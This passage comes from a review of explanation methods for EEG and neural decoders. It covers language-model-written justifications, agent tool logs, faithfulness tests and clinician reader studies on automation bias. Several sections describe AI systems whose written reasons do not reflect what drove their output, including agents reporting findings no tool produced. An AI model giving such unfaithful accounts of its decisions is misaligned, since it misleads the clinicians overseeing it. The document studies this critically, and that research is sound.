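If the meaning of the descriptions helped the decoder, wrong descriptions should lower its accuracy. Wen and colleagues tested this by reassigning the descriptions before training, so that every class had another class's description. Accuracy on classes seen in training did not change significantly in any of the three tasks. In this setting, the description works as a label. The learned conversion of the text can undo the swap, so the decoder could learn to match recordings of "you" with a sentence about a different word.

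The meaning of the descriptions did matter for flickering targets that were missing from the training data. Visual areas of the brain respond at the frequency of the flicker, and the descriptions state that frequency, for example "A neural SSVEP signal at 10.6 Hz". A decoder that has learned how descriptions and brain responses change together can recognise a new frequency from its description. Training with swapped descriptions reduced accuracy on the new frequencies almost to chance. Wen and colleagues did not observe this ability for new words in the speech task.

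Even a correct match doesn't explain why the decoder chose a word. The description "The participant is speaking the word: you" names the output but not what in the signal led to it. Wen and colleagues also used integrated gradients to score the words of the description. As expected, "you" contributed most, since it is the only part of the sentence that differs between classes. The accompanying electrode map is more informative, but it needs the same faithfulness tests as any other attribution map.

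Descriptions could come closer to giving reasons for a decoder's output if they named properties that several words share, such as "begins with closed lips". Developers could change this to "begins with open lips" and check whether the match gets worse for words that start with P, B or M and better for others. Even if the match changed in this way, the phrase would be open to the same doubt as a concept score.

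## Justifications written by language models

A large language model can write paragraphs of reasons in the style of a neurologist's report, instead of one-sentence descriptions of each class, and several groups have built such models into EEG systems. How much these paragraphs reveal about a decision depends on what input the language model receives and how the text relates to the decision.

Suppose a scalp EEG recording from a 55-year-old patient contains slow waves over the left temple, which a neurologist would call abnormal. The recording also contains a burst of noise from the jaw muscles. A detector correctly labels the recording "abnormal", but only because of the muscle noise, which happened to be more common in the abnormal recordings in its training data. A faithful justification would mention the muscle noise, even though a neurologist would expect it to mention the slow waves.

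### Comments on an attribution map

In the last step of EEG-Xplain, the framework Ma and Wang used to compare attribution maps, a language model writes a report for an expert to review. The model receives the scores for channels, time segments and frequency bands, as structured data or pictures, along with measures of how faithful the maps are. It adds confidence scores to uncertain conclusions. The report does not affect the label or the maps.

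The text therefore depends on the map, the prompt and what the language model has learned about EEG. It can explain the decision incorrectly if the map misrepresents the detector, as some of the maps for BIOT probably did, or if the language model misinterprets a faithful map.

The prompt makes misinterpretation more likely, because it tells the language model to relate the scores to the functions of brain regions and the physiological meaning of rhythms. For the invented recording, a faithful map would highlight the left temporal electrodes. The language model could then write that the detector had found temporal slowing, a common sign of an abnormal EEG. The channel map fits this explanation as well as it fits muscle noise. A frequency map could distinguish slowing from muscle noise, since slow waves lie below about 8 Hz and muscle noise mostly above 20 Hz. But the language model would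 have to give that map more weight than the textbook pattern.

Ma and Wang make a similar leap when they discuss depression. Earlier studies link depression to an imbalance in alpha activity between the left and right frontal areas, but the maps were nearly symmetrical. Ma and Wang suggest, without testing it, that the model probably uses the imbalance implicitly. A language model that had learned from the same literature could easily write the same explanation.

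Ma and Wang also propose to count the language model's judgement of physiological plausibility as supplementary evidence that the maps are valid. This is close to circular, because the prompt asks the model for a physiological interpretation and it can usually supply one. They score only the maps and call the written reports a preliminary exploration.

### From signal to text without a separate decoder

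Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroNarrator*, trained a model to describe ten seconds of EEG in writing. GPT-4.1 wrote the training texts, one for each of 160,249 segments from 16 public datasets. It worked from a template containing the dataset's label, details about the person, the power in six frequency bands, and a grouping of the channels by power. It also had these values for preceding segments, but not the waveforms.

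NeuroNarrator itself does receive the signal. One network converts the waveforms in a segment into numbers, and another converts a picture of the voltages across the scalp at the segment's midpoint. A language model, Qwen3-4B, writes the text from these numbers and those of up to three preceding segments.

NeuroNarrator's label is a phrase in the text it generates, and Wang and colleagues extract it with fixed rules. The system therefore has no separate decision for the text to explain. For the invented recording, it might write that the EEG is abnormal, that theta power (4–8 Hz) has risen and that power is highest over the left temple. All three statements could be true even if the muscle noise alone had led to the word "abnormal".

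The training texts do little to connect labels with reasons. In the published example, the text first states that a 19-year-old woman is doing mental arithmetic, then lists changes in band power and the regions with the most power. The only link is a remark that the patterns reflect the task. The model also generates each word from those before it, so an explanation written after the label cannot have influenced the label. The model could write "abnormal" and then, based on that label, describe what abnormal recordings usually look like.

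#### What the scores cover

Wang and colleagues compared the texts with GPT-4.1's reference texts for 13,714 segments from people who were not in the training data. They report three averages:

- BERTScore was 0.731. It matches the words of the two texts by their meaning in context, with 1 for identical texts.
- ROUGE-L was 0.379. It measures the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order.
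- Fact-F1 was 0.703. It uses rules to find factual statements and combines the share of the model's facts that are correct with the share of the reference's facts that the model includes.

The researchers conclude from Fact-F1 that the model minimises invented content, but the accuracy of the labels makes this hard to accept. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class.

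| Task | Fact-F1 | Label accuracy, NeuroNarrator | Label accuracy, best specialised model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six types of EEG event (TUEV) | 0.694 | 19.2% | 42.2% | 16.7% |
| Slowing, seizure or background (TUSL) | 0.653 | 31.5% | 45.2% | 33.3% |
| Normal or abnormal (TUAB) | 0.736 | 70.8% | 83.5% | 50% |
| Mental workload | 0.741 | 58.4% | 75.5% | 50% |
| Emotion (SEED) | 0.741 | 61.7% | 62.4% | 33.3% |
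| Sleep stage (HMC) | 0.757 | 75.0% | 69.9% | 20% |

NeuroNarrator beat every specialised model at sleep staging and did no better than guessing on TUSL, yet its Fact-F1 differed by only about 0.1 between these tasks. Most of the scored facts must therefore concern something other than the label, probably band power and location, which can be easy to guess. EEG is usually strongest at the lowest frequencies, so a model that always wrote "delta power is highest" would often be right. A noise control would show how much of the 0.703 score depends on the recording.

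Wang and colleagues argue that the low label accuracy does not reflect a limit on the model's ability to interpret EEG, because the specialised models it was compared with were trained separately for each task. The comparison is uneven, but that doesn't explain accuracy close to chance. If the text is meant to justify the label, a correct remark about delta power does not help when the label is wrong.

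GPT-4.1 also graded the texts on a scale from 0 to 5, with one point each for the event, the location, the main frequency band, its trend and changes in other bands. It had written the reference texts, so it may have favoured similar wording. Wang and colleagues had experts score 1,500 of the texts and found a similar distribution of scores, but the distributions could match even if the experts and GPT-4.1 disagreed about individual texts.

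### Agents that call analysis tools

An agent is a language model that can run other programs, read their results and decide what to run next. *EEGAgent* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave the language model Qwen3-235B nine tools for EEG. Five are trained classifiers that detect, for example, seizures or muscle noise. The others read out patient details or compute simple quantities such as amplitude and the similarity of the left and right sides.

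In one demonstration, a user asked about the sixth minute of a recording. The agent ran a classifier, which returned a high probability of slow waves. The agent then measured the amplitude on each channel, took into account that the patient was elderly, and reported persistent slow waves across the whole head.

Sameh, Kuruppu and colleagues (2026) built *ERIA*, a similar agent that uses a smaller language model, which hospitals can run on their own computers. The model receives only the results of its tools, never the waveforms. For the invented recording, a screening tool might give a 0.83 probability of slowing, and the model might then measure the amplitudes and write "abnormal EEG with left temporal slowing".

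The text depends on the tool results, the instructions, any reference passages the agent looks up and the language model's general knowledge. The text can give the wrong reason in two ways. First, the screening tool is a neural network, and its output of 0.83 could have come from the muscle noise. Second, the agent could reach its conclusion from the patient's age or general knowledge and mention the tool results only because a report should contain them.

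#### What a tool log proves

Developers can save every tool call and its result in a log. The log shows which analyses the agent ran, on which seconds and channels, and what they returned. A reader can repeat an analysis, or notice that the agent never examined the last part of a recording. Readers can't check NeuroNarrator's text this way, because it comes with no separate measurements.

Readers can also use a log to find statements that have no analysis behind them. Sameh and colleagues used an automatic procedure to rewrite ERIA's instructions until its reports agreed better with physicians' reports. The new instructions told the agent to look for sleep spindles and K-complexes, two brief waveforms typical of sleep, although ERIA has no detector for either. If a report mentioned spindles, a reader could see from the log that no dedicated detector had found them. Sameh and colleagues kept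 the instruction for their tests and suggest that future systems check instructions against the available tools.

But the log does not prove that the conclusion followed from the results. EEGAgent's sample report, on a 55-year-old woman, describes "focal epileptiform discharges" with a seizure probability of 72%, then states that no seizures were detected. These statements may be compatible, since Zhao and colleagues counted three kinds of epileptiform discharge as positive cases in their detection test, and the tool's "seizure" score may therefore indicate discharges. Even so, the log would contain only the 72%, and the language model would have supplied the step from that number to "discharges, but no seizures".

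The report also calls a weak 10 Hz rhythm "consistent with normal aging". Before any analysis, EEGAgent receives a summary of how EEG changes with age, which includes weak alpha rhythms in older people. The phrase could therefore come from a measurement, from this summary or from both. In their discussion of the report, Zhao and colleagues describe the rhythm as slowed, which contradicts the report.

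#### How the agents were scored

Zhao and colleagues did not score EEGAgent's report writing numerically because they had no physicians' reports for their recordings, but they did test how well the agent finds epileptiform discharges. They counted a detection as correct if it was on the right channel and overlapped the expert's marking for more than 70% of the total time covered by the two. The hit rate was 69.30% and the false rate was 44.77%. If the false rate is the share of detections without a matching event, nearly half of the agent's detections were false.

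Sameh and colleagues had 200 recordings with reports by epilepsy specialists and kept 100 of them for the final test. Another language model compared ERIA's report with the specialist's in up to seven areas and scored each one as 0, 0.5 or 1. The overall score is a weighted average over the areas that the specialist's report covers:

S = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight

The weights are 0.25 for background activity, 0.20 for seizures, 0.15 for discharges between seizures, and 0.10 each for sleep, local abnormalities, the overall classification as normal or abnormal, and the final impression. Rewriting the instructions raised the average score on the test recordings from 0.5052 to 0.6024. A report could score 0.60 by agreeing on background, seizures and discharges while being wrong about everything else, including whether the EEG was normal.

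With the new instructions, the agent's average number of tool calls on the validation recordings rose from 33.72 to 46.78. It checked for sleep at the beginning, middle and end of 98% of the recordings, up from 40%. Sameh and colleagues take this as evidence that the instructions changed the analysis and not just the wording. They are right that the analysis changed, but more tool calls don't show that the agent's conclusions depended on the results. The scoring model could not check this because it received only the two reports, without the log or the EEG.

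The better agreement with specialists only partly carried over to other tests. On a benchmark of ten-second recordings, ERIA answered 71.11% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with both the old and the new instructions, compared with 80.00% for a model trained to read pictures of EEG.

### A detector that copies earlier reports

*Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes IED-RAG, a system that separates the decision from the written justification. Much like ProtoEEG-kNN, it chooses the label by a vote among similar stored examples, and it reports a discharge if the share of those examples labelled as containing one reaches a set threshold.

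A language model then receives up to three reports from the nearest neighbours and has to copy the most relevant one word for word. If the system finds no discharge, it uses a standard report for a normal EEG.

Copying prevents the language model from inventing findings, but the copied report describes someone else's recording or another moment in the same patient's EEG. Suppose four of five neighbours contain discharges, and the language model copies a report about spikes on the right side of the head. The vote counted only whether discharges were present, not where they were, so the new patient's spikes may be on the left. The published prompt also contains no information about the new recording apart from the retrieved reports, so the language model has little basis for choosing the most relevant one.

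Zhu and colleagues ran a useful control. They kept the vote unchanged and replaced the neighbours' reports with random ones, drawn either from the whole training set or from examples with the same label as the prediction. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure the overlap in sequences of one to four words between the copied report and the correct one.

| Source of the copied report | Children's hospital | TUEV |
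|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.31 | 50.19 |
| Random, same label as the prediction | 73.56 | 61.79 |
| Neighbours, network trained without reports | 83.80 | 64.77 |
| Neighbours, full system | 89.61 | 64.14 |

A random report with the right kind of label already scored 73.56 at the hospital, because EEG reports share many standard phrases. NeuroNarrator's text scores are hard to interpret without a similar baseline.

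Zhu and colleagues conclude that finding similar cases is essential for explanations that go beyond the label. The hospital results seem to support this, with a gain of 16 points over random reports with the same label, but the data came from only 11 children, and each child's recordings supplied both training and test examples. The examples were five seconds long and started every 0.05 seconds, so successive ones shared 99% of their signal. A test example's nearest neighbour could therefore be almost the same five seconds, with the same report. On TUEV, where training and test recordings were separate, the gain was only 2.35 points. The reports there came from templates based on the type and location of the event, not from clinicians.

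The control also shows that the report does not influence the decision. If Zhu and colleagues replaced every report with an unrelated one, each recording would keep its label. As in ProtoEEG-kNN, the faithful explanation of the decision is the list of neighbours with their labels.

### Correct reports with the wrong reason

All of these text scores compare a report with another report or with measurements of the signal, so they measure accuracy. For the invented recording, a specialist would write "left temporal slowing", and a language model might write the same. A spectral analysis would confirm the slow waves, and every score would be excellent, even though the detector had responded to the jaw muscles. If the language model instead wrote "the detector relied on muscle noise", the text would be faithful but would score badly against the specialist's report.

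Optimising for agreement could therefore make the reports less faithful. The procedure that rewrote ERIA's instructions rewards reports that resemble a physician's. If one of the tools responds to muscle noise, a report that attributes the tool's result to slow waves will often score higher than one that identifies the noise as the cause.

A clinician who wants a draft report still needs it to describe the patient accurately. NeuroNarrator, EEGAgent and ERIA may be useful for drafting such reports even if their texts don't explain any decision. However, the texts' agreement with experts is not evidence that a detector's label had a sound basis.

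### Tests that could refute a justification

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a check on an explanation must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. For written justifications, this means changing something and checking whether the text and the decision change together.

Developers can test whether a text depends on the map by assigning the channel scores to the wrong electrodes and asking the language model for a new text. If the shuffled map highlights the back of the head but the new text still describes slow waves at the left temple, the language model did not get its reason from the map. To measure this, developers could give readers a map and two texts, one describing that map and one describing a shuffled version. If readers choose correctly only half the time, the texts contain no usable information about the map. A good result would show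 that the text is faithful to the map, but whether the map is faithful to the decoder would need a separate test.

Developers can test whether a justification depends on the label by keeping the map and telling the language model that the detector chose the opposite label. If a map highlights the front of the head, the text might describe disturbed frontal activity when the label is "depression" and, with equal confidence, normal frontal activity when it is "healthy". A reader could not then learn from either text whether the map supports the label. For NeuroNarrator, developers could force the text to begin with "abnormal" or "normal" for the same recording. If the sentences about band power also changed, they would depend on the label as well as the signal.

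If the text cites slow waves as the reason, developers can test this by filtering them out and running the detector again. In the invented case, the probability of "abnormal" might fall only from 0.85 to 0.83 without the slow waves, but to 0.20 without the muscle noise, which would refute the text. As a control, developers should also remove an equally large part of the signal that the text does not mention.

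*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) that inserts random adjectives into a sentence. If an added word changes the model's label, the new explanation should mention that word. Faithfulness can't be judged from cases where the label stays the same. For EEG, developers could add an artificial spike to 200 normal recordings. If the label changed in 50 of them and the explanation failed to mention a spike in 20 of those, the failure rate would be 40% of the changed cases, or 10% of all recordings. A system that lists every waveform could pass this test without identifying the one that mattered, so developers should combine it with the removal test.

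*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which one language model reads another's answer and explanation, then predicts the other model's answer to a changed question. The instructions state that the other model makes mistakes, so the reader should predict its actual answer, not the correct one. For an EEG detector, the reader could receive a recording, the detector's label and the justification, then predict the label for the same recording without muscle noise. If the detector had relied on that noise, a reader who believed it relied on slow waves would wrongly predict "abnormal".

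The prediction test needs a comparison group that sees the label but no justification. If readers predict 70% of the responses correctly with the justification and 68% without it, the justification has added almost nothing. Readers want a justification to help them predict how the decoder will behave when the recording changes, and this test, though demanding, comes closest to measuring that.

None of the five EEG papers reports any of these tests for its written justifications. The random reports in IED-RAG come closest, but Zhu and colleagues measured how well the text matched the correct report, not whether it explained the vote. Wang and colleagues found that NeuroNarrator's texts became less accurate when they removed parts of its input, most consistently the preceding segments. This shows that those parts help the model describe the EEG, but not that the description explains the label.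 Avramidis and colleagues inserted artificial seizure patterns into EEG, but the models they tested produced no text. To run these tests on written justifications, researchers would mainly need to combine existing methods.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Many recent language models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, unlike a comment on a finished decision. Agents such as ERIA similarly read one tool result before they choose the next tool.

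Whether the answer really depends on the written steps is a question for experiment. *LIFT* (2025) changes one step and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes:

faithfulness of step i = log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, steps with step i changed)

Suppose an agent gives "abnormal" a probability of 0.80 after writing "theta power is raised over the left temple". If the probability falls to 0.20 when developers change "raised" to "normal", the sentence scores log(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39. If it falls only to 0.78, the score is about 0.03, and the sentence had almost no influence on the answer. *LIFT* also uses such interventions to train models whose answers depend more on their reasoning.

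*RFEval* (2026) inserts a whole passage of contrary reasoning and examines how this affects the rest of the output. It also requires the reasoning, explanation and answer to form a coherent argument. A model would fail if it accepted that theta power is normal and then concluded "abnormal because of raised theta power". *RFEval* describes its definition of faithfulness as a practical substitute for a complete account of a model's computation, which would include internal values that nobody could interpret.

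These methods suit EEG agents because developers can edit a tool result as easily as a sentence. They could change the probability of slowing from 0.83 to 0.05 and let the agent finish its report. If the report still described left temporal slowing, the agent's conclusion would not have depended on the result it cited.

Such a test covers only the reasons stated in the text. An answer can depend on both a stated step and an unstated factor, as in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues. Developers of an EEG agent could check for this by changing the patient's age from 30 to 80 without changing the recording. If the conclusion changed from "abnormal slowing" to "normal", the report should give age as a reason. EEGAgent's sample report mentions ageing, but only this kind of test could show whether its reports mention age whenever it affects the conclusion.

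Results from language tasks can't be used to estimate a failure rate for EEG systems, because the models, prompts and information differ. They also apply only to the language model's part of the system. If ERIA's conclusion changed whenever developers changed the slowing probability, the report would be faithful about how the agent used that number. The screening network that produced the probability would still need its own test, because the value of 0.83 could have come from jaw muscle activity.

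## How clinicians use explanations to check a decoder

Filtering out slow waves and running a detector again can show whether an explanation describes the detector's computation, but finding out whether the explanation helps clinicians catch more of the detector's mistakes takes an experiment with readers. One of the few such experiments for EEG tested ProtoPMed-EEG, the decoder that compares intensive-care recordings with 45 prototypes.

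### The ProtoPMed-EEG reader study

In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked medical staff to sort 100 recordings into the decoder's six classes or answer "no idea". Eight of the 13 people invited finished the study. The group included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors with backgrounds such as neurology, stroke medicine and dermatology. None was an EEG expert, and all received basic training materials on the patterns.

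Each reader classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the decoder's help and once without. Barnett and colleagues randomly chose which readers would have help first. They shuffled the recordings between the two tasks so that nobody could remember answers by their position, and they gave readers no feedback.

In the round with help, the screen showed the new recording, one prototype and a bar chart of the decoder's probabilities for the six classes. It left out the full interface's scores and map, so the study did not test them.

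Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Barnett and colleagues also published each reader's results in a preprint, so one can check whether practice explains the improvement. The table shows the average results for each order of the two rounds.

| First round | Readers | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with help | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 5 | 45.6% | 72.6% | 27.0 |
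| With help | 3 | 49.3% | 69.3% | 20.0 |

Suppose help adds h points in either round and practice adds p points in the second. Readers who had help second benefited from both, so h + p = 27. For readers who had help first, practice raised their unaided score, so h − p = 20. This gives h = 23.5 and p = 3.5. Practice therefore seems to explain little of the gain, although the estimate is rough with so few readers and assumes that the decoder's help had no lasting effect.

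Individual gains ranged from 11 to 39 points. Barnett and colleagues tested each reader separately and found a significant improvement for all eight. The smallest gain had a one-sided p-value of 0.043, which would not be significant after correcting for eight tests, but the group's improvement is still convincing.

The test recordings were probably easier to classify than those on a normal hospital shift. Barnett and colleagues chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, whereas pairs of experts agreed on an average of only 52% of labels in the full dataset. The test set also included equal numbers of recordings from all six classes, so readers saw far more seizures than they would in practice.

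#### How much the prototypes contributed

No reader saw the decoder's predictions without a prototype, so the study can't show how much of the 24-point gain came from the explanation and how much from the rest of the system.

The predictions alone could have produced all of it. Suppose the decoder labelled 85 of the 100 recordings correctly. A reader who never looked at the prototypes, copied the decoder's top class for 63% of the recordings and judged the rest alone would score

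0.63 × 85% + 0.37 × 47% ≈ 71%

Barnett and colleagues write that their explanations "help users gauge the appropriate level of trust for a specific prediction", but their study did not measure this. Readers took 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without. They may have spent the extra time comparing the prototype with the new recording, or reading a fuller screen. In the comments, one reader found the probabilities useful, and another thought the system was weakest at finding comparable EEGs.

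Agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62%, but this is weak evidence of better judgement, because two readers who copy their answers from the same bar chart will agree even when the chart is wrong.

A follow-up study could separate the effects by showing one group of readers only the bar chart, a second group the chart with a prototype, and a third group the chart with a random recording from the predicted class. If random recordings helped as much as prototypes, readers would be benefiting from seeing an example of the class, and the similarity computed by the decoder would add nothing.

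### When the advice is wrong

Barnett and colleagues don't report separate results for the recordings the decoder misclassified, and an overall accuracy of 71% is compatible with very different behaviour on them. The table continues the invented case in which the decoder classifies 85 recordings correctly and 15 incorrectly.

| Readers | Correct when the decoder is right | Correct when the decoder is wrong | Total |
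|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the advice critically | 64 of 85 | 7 of 15 | 71 |
| Usually follow the advice | 68 of 85 | 3 of 15 | 71 |

If all recordings were equally hard, readers without help would get about seven of the 15 right. When the decoder is wrong, the critical readers do as well as they would without help, while the readers who usually follow it lose more than half of those correct answers. The difference would matter in a hospital where, as Barnett and colleagues propose, the system acts as an interim consultant because no neurologist is available. There may be nobody there who can correct a wrong label.

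Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

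| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it, and the very experienced radiologists were still wrong about more than half of the mammograms with bad advice. An overall average would have hidden this. If the first column holds for the 28 correct suggestions among the last 40, these radiologists rated about 71% of those 40 mammograms correctly, the same as the EEG readers with help. However, a real product might be wrong much less often than 30% of the time, and the review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

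In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a support tool called ADIS made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. This gap may partly reflect the tool failing on harder cases. Clinicians also reported more confidence with the tool than without it (1.33 versus 1.09). The paper reports this difference as significant, although its p-value of 0.058 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Their confidence did not vary with the tool's accuracy, so it may be a poor guide to when the advice is wrong.

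#### How an explanation could help or harm

These results show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but not whether explanations make this better or worse, because neither comparison tested advice with an explanation against the same advice without one. Both effects are plausible. A clinician who sees that a prototype looks nothing like the patient's EEG may reject a wrong label, but a prototype that looks right may persuade a doubtful clinician to accept one.

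An experiment would have to record how often clinicians accept the decoder's advice when it is correct and when it is wrong. The difference between the two rates measures how well they tell good advice from bad. In the invented results below, the decoder is right in 80 of 100 cases. Clinicians always find the correct label when they reject wrong advice, and always choose a wrong label when they reject correct advice.

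| What clinicians see | Accept correct advice | Accept wrong advice | Difference in points | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90% | 60% | 30 | 80 |
| Label and persuasive explanation | 95% | 70% | 25 | 82 |
| Label and explanation that exposes errors | 90% | 30% | 60 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation makes clinicians worse at telling good advice from bad, yet they label more cases correctly. Because the decoder is usually right, almost anything that makes clinicians follow it more often will raise their average accuracy. A study that reports only average accuracy therefore can't show whether an explanation helps clinicians oversee the decoder.

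Testing is most urgent for written justifications. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident text from a language model strengthens automation bias, but the studies it found had not tested this directly. An experiment could test this by giving neurologists a set of EEG labels, half of them wrong, and showing the justifications to only half of the neurologists.

### What clinicians want to see

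For *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists between August 2024 and January 2025. Sixteen were in Germany and four in Switzerland. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average and were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer worked from a guide but could follow up on answers. The team then sorted the answers into themes.

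| View or request | Clinicians (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Main concerns are about the output, such as its safety and benefit to patients | 11 |
| Charts and summary statistics would help them understand the training data | 9 |
| Technical details such as the number of layers have little value for them | 9 |
| The system needs clearly defined safety limits | 7 |
| Doubts that training data cover the full range of symptoms | 4 |
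| Access to the raw data | 3 |
| Interest in formal explanation methods, mentioned without prompting | 3 |

These counts may understate how many clinicians care about a topic, since some may care about it without having raised it. The sample also leaves out many points of view, as 18 of the 20 clinicians were men and all had published in the field. Few AI-driven stimulators are in routine use so far, so most answers were about systems the clinicians had to imagine.

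Most of these requests don't require an explanation of how the decoder computed an output. A clinician who treats Parkinson's patients with little tremor can learn from a chart of the training data whether it included such patients. A hard limit on the stimulation current protects a patient even if nobody understands why the decoder's output exceeded the limit.

English clinicians gave similar answers about computerised readings of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, 23 clinicians valued explainability but did not consider it essential if the system was accurate. They also wanted it to fit into their work without adding mental effort. Both studies record preferences, and clinicians may prefer explanations that do not improve their decisions.

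#### The hormone that stood for a medication

One clinician in the German and Swiss interviews described a project with a start-up in which a hormone level was statistically significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" because the hormone level indicated a medication that only very sick patients received.

The model had learned a real correlation, which could have made its predictions accurate in that dataset. But if doctors began prescribing the medication earlier, the hormone level would no longer indicate severe illness, and the predictions would get worse. Three of the 20 clinicians had a related worry about noise and artefacts in brain recordings, and wanted developers to report how they removed them.

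The hormone example is a good argument for faithful explanations. The clinician could object because the analysis revealed that the model relied on something that made no medical sense. If the developers had shown only factors that doctors expect to see, the clinician would have had no reason to object.

The interviewed clinicians were more inclined to trust a system whose recommendations matched their own reasoning or "gut feeling". Such agreement can reassure a clinician who is already right, but it can't reveal when the clinician and the system are both wrong. Relying on agreement could also lead clinicians to reject correct advice that surprises them, which is when a second opinion would help most.

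#### Which explanations developers supply

The 2026 scoping review by Schopp and colleagues, which found explanation methods in only 14 of 161 closed-loop studies, also counted the types:

- six studies used feature importance, which ranks inputs by how much they contribute to predictions;
- four used SHAP;
- two used other measures of feature relevance;
- one used Grad-CAM;
- one used generative causal explanations, in a study of depression.

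Nine of the 14 studies were among the review's 42 on deep brain stimulation, and only three were among its 71 on brain–computer interfaces. These figures cover what researchers applied during development and don't show that any clinician used the results to check a device.

Nearly all of these methods rank or highlight inputs, while most of the interviewed clinicians asked about training data, safety and patient benefit. Input rankings can still help the engineers who test a system. One clinician repeatedly argued that developers need to understand the algorithm to find errors, even if doctors don't need to.

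### The case for clinically meaningful explainability

In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp, D’Imperio and colleagues (2026) build on the interviews and argue that existing methods aim to expose an algorithm's structure, which clinicians don't need when treating a patient. They say explanations should be "interpretable, actionable, and relevant within clinical reasoning", and developers should judge them by how well they support clinical decisions and patients' well-being.

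Their example is a system that recommends the first stimulation settings for someone with Parkinson's disease. It would explain its recommendation with:

- the patient data that informed the recommendation;
- the effects of comparable settings on symptoms and side effects in the past;
- the relevant clinical literature;
- the expected benefit and the safety considerations.

Only the patient data would describe how the system reached its recommendation. The other information could be accurate even if the system had chosen the settings for a bad reason. Suppose the system recommends 3 milliamperes because one hospital used that setting for most patients in the training data, and the screen cites trials in which 3 milliamperes reduced tremor. The trials would help a neurologist judge whether the setting is reasonable, but they would not show that the system was repeating one hospital's habit.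 A neurologist who thought the system had relied on the trials would trust it too much with a patient who needs a different setting.

Schopp and colleagues include faithfulness in their framework as "computational fidelity", one of its three dimensions. They want clinical studies to measure both how faithfully an explanation represents the model and how useful it is. This is sensible, but they don't explain what should happen when the two goals conflict. They also write that an explanation fails ethically if it is "technically precise but undermines clinician confidence or patient understanding".

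A good explanation should sometimes lower a clinician's confidence in a model, so that rule is wrong about confidence, though it is right about explanations nobody can follow. If a Parkinson's classifier responds to noise from a trembling arm, an accurate explanation should make the neurologist trust its labels less. The clinician who noticed the hormone also had good reason to lose confidence in that model.

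The framework also relies on the interviews for its claim that clinicians prioritise feature importance. Only three of the 20 interviewed had expressed interest in formal methods of this kind without being asked. Others may have liked the idea when asked, but the interviews did not test whether ranking features by importance helped clinicians find errors.

#### Feedback from clinicians who have seen the advice

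Schopp and colleagues illustrate their proposal with NeuroXplain, a design for a dashboard that would work with Medtronic's Summit RC+S, a brain stimulator for research. It would display brain signals, symptoms and current settings next to the AI's recommendation. Clinicians could label recommendations "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the system would learn from these labels. The software would also automatically record when a clinician's decision agreed with the recommendation.

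Automation bias could make this feedback falsely confirm the system's suggestions. Suppose a clinician working alone would have chosen 2 milliamperes but accepts the system's suggestion of 3. The software records a match, although the clinician made no independent judgement. After many such cases, the system would appear to agree closely with experts and might learn to repeat its mistakes. Developers could avoid this by asking clinicians for their own setting before showing the recommendation, at least in a random sample of cases.

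Training a system on plausibility labels has a similar weakness, because it rewards the system for recommending what clinicians expect, whether or not patients improve. The system would learn better from patients' later symptoms and side effects.

NeuroXplain is a dashboard design whose screens show invented data, and no experiment has shown that it improves decisions. Its emphasis on useful information is still reasonable, because past results, safety limits and training data can help a clinician oversee a device even though they don't describe the computation behind an output. The dashboard should show this information separately from explanations of the computation, so that clinicians can tell which statements describe how the output was produced and which only support the recommendation.

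### An explained classifier in depression treatment

An explanation can also produce something clinicians might use directly. *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the scoping review's only study with generative causal explanations. It studied people with depression who received stimulation in the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain. According to the review, the study used electrical recordings from six participants, and the explanation method helped to identify a biomarker, a measurable sign of a patient's condition.

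*Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* notes that patients recover at very different rates. A physiological marker could help doctors follow each recovery and perhaps let a device adjust its own stimulation. To find such a marker, the researchers applied a generative causal explainer to a trained network.

One kind of explainer learns a few factors from which it can produce recordings like those the network receives. It arranges these factors so that changing certain ones changes the network's output. Researchers can raise or lower one factor and see how the resulting recording changes, for example whether power rises in one frequency band and falls in another. They can then measure the same pattern in new recordings and track it over time.

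Researchers can also use an explanation to find a candidate marker of depression, rather than to check a single label. They can then compare the marker with doctors' ratings of depression in new patients. A marker that follows recovery would be useful even if it described the original network imperfectly. If the network had learned the wrong thing, the marker would be poor even if the explanation were perfectly faithful.

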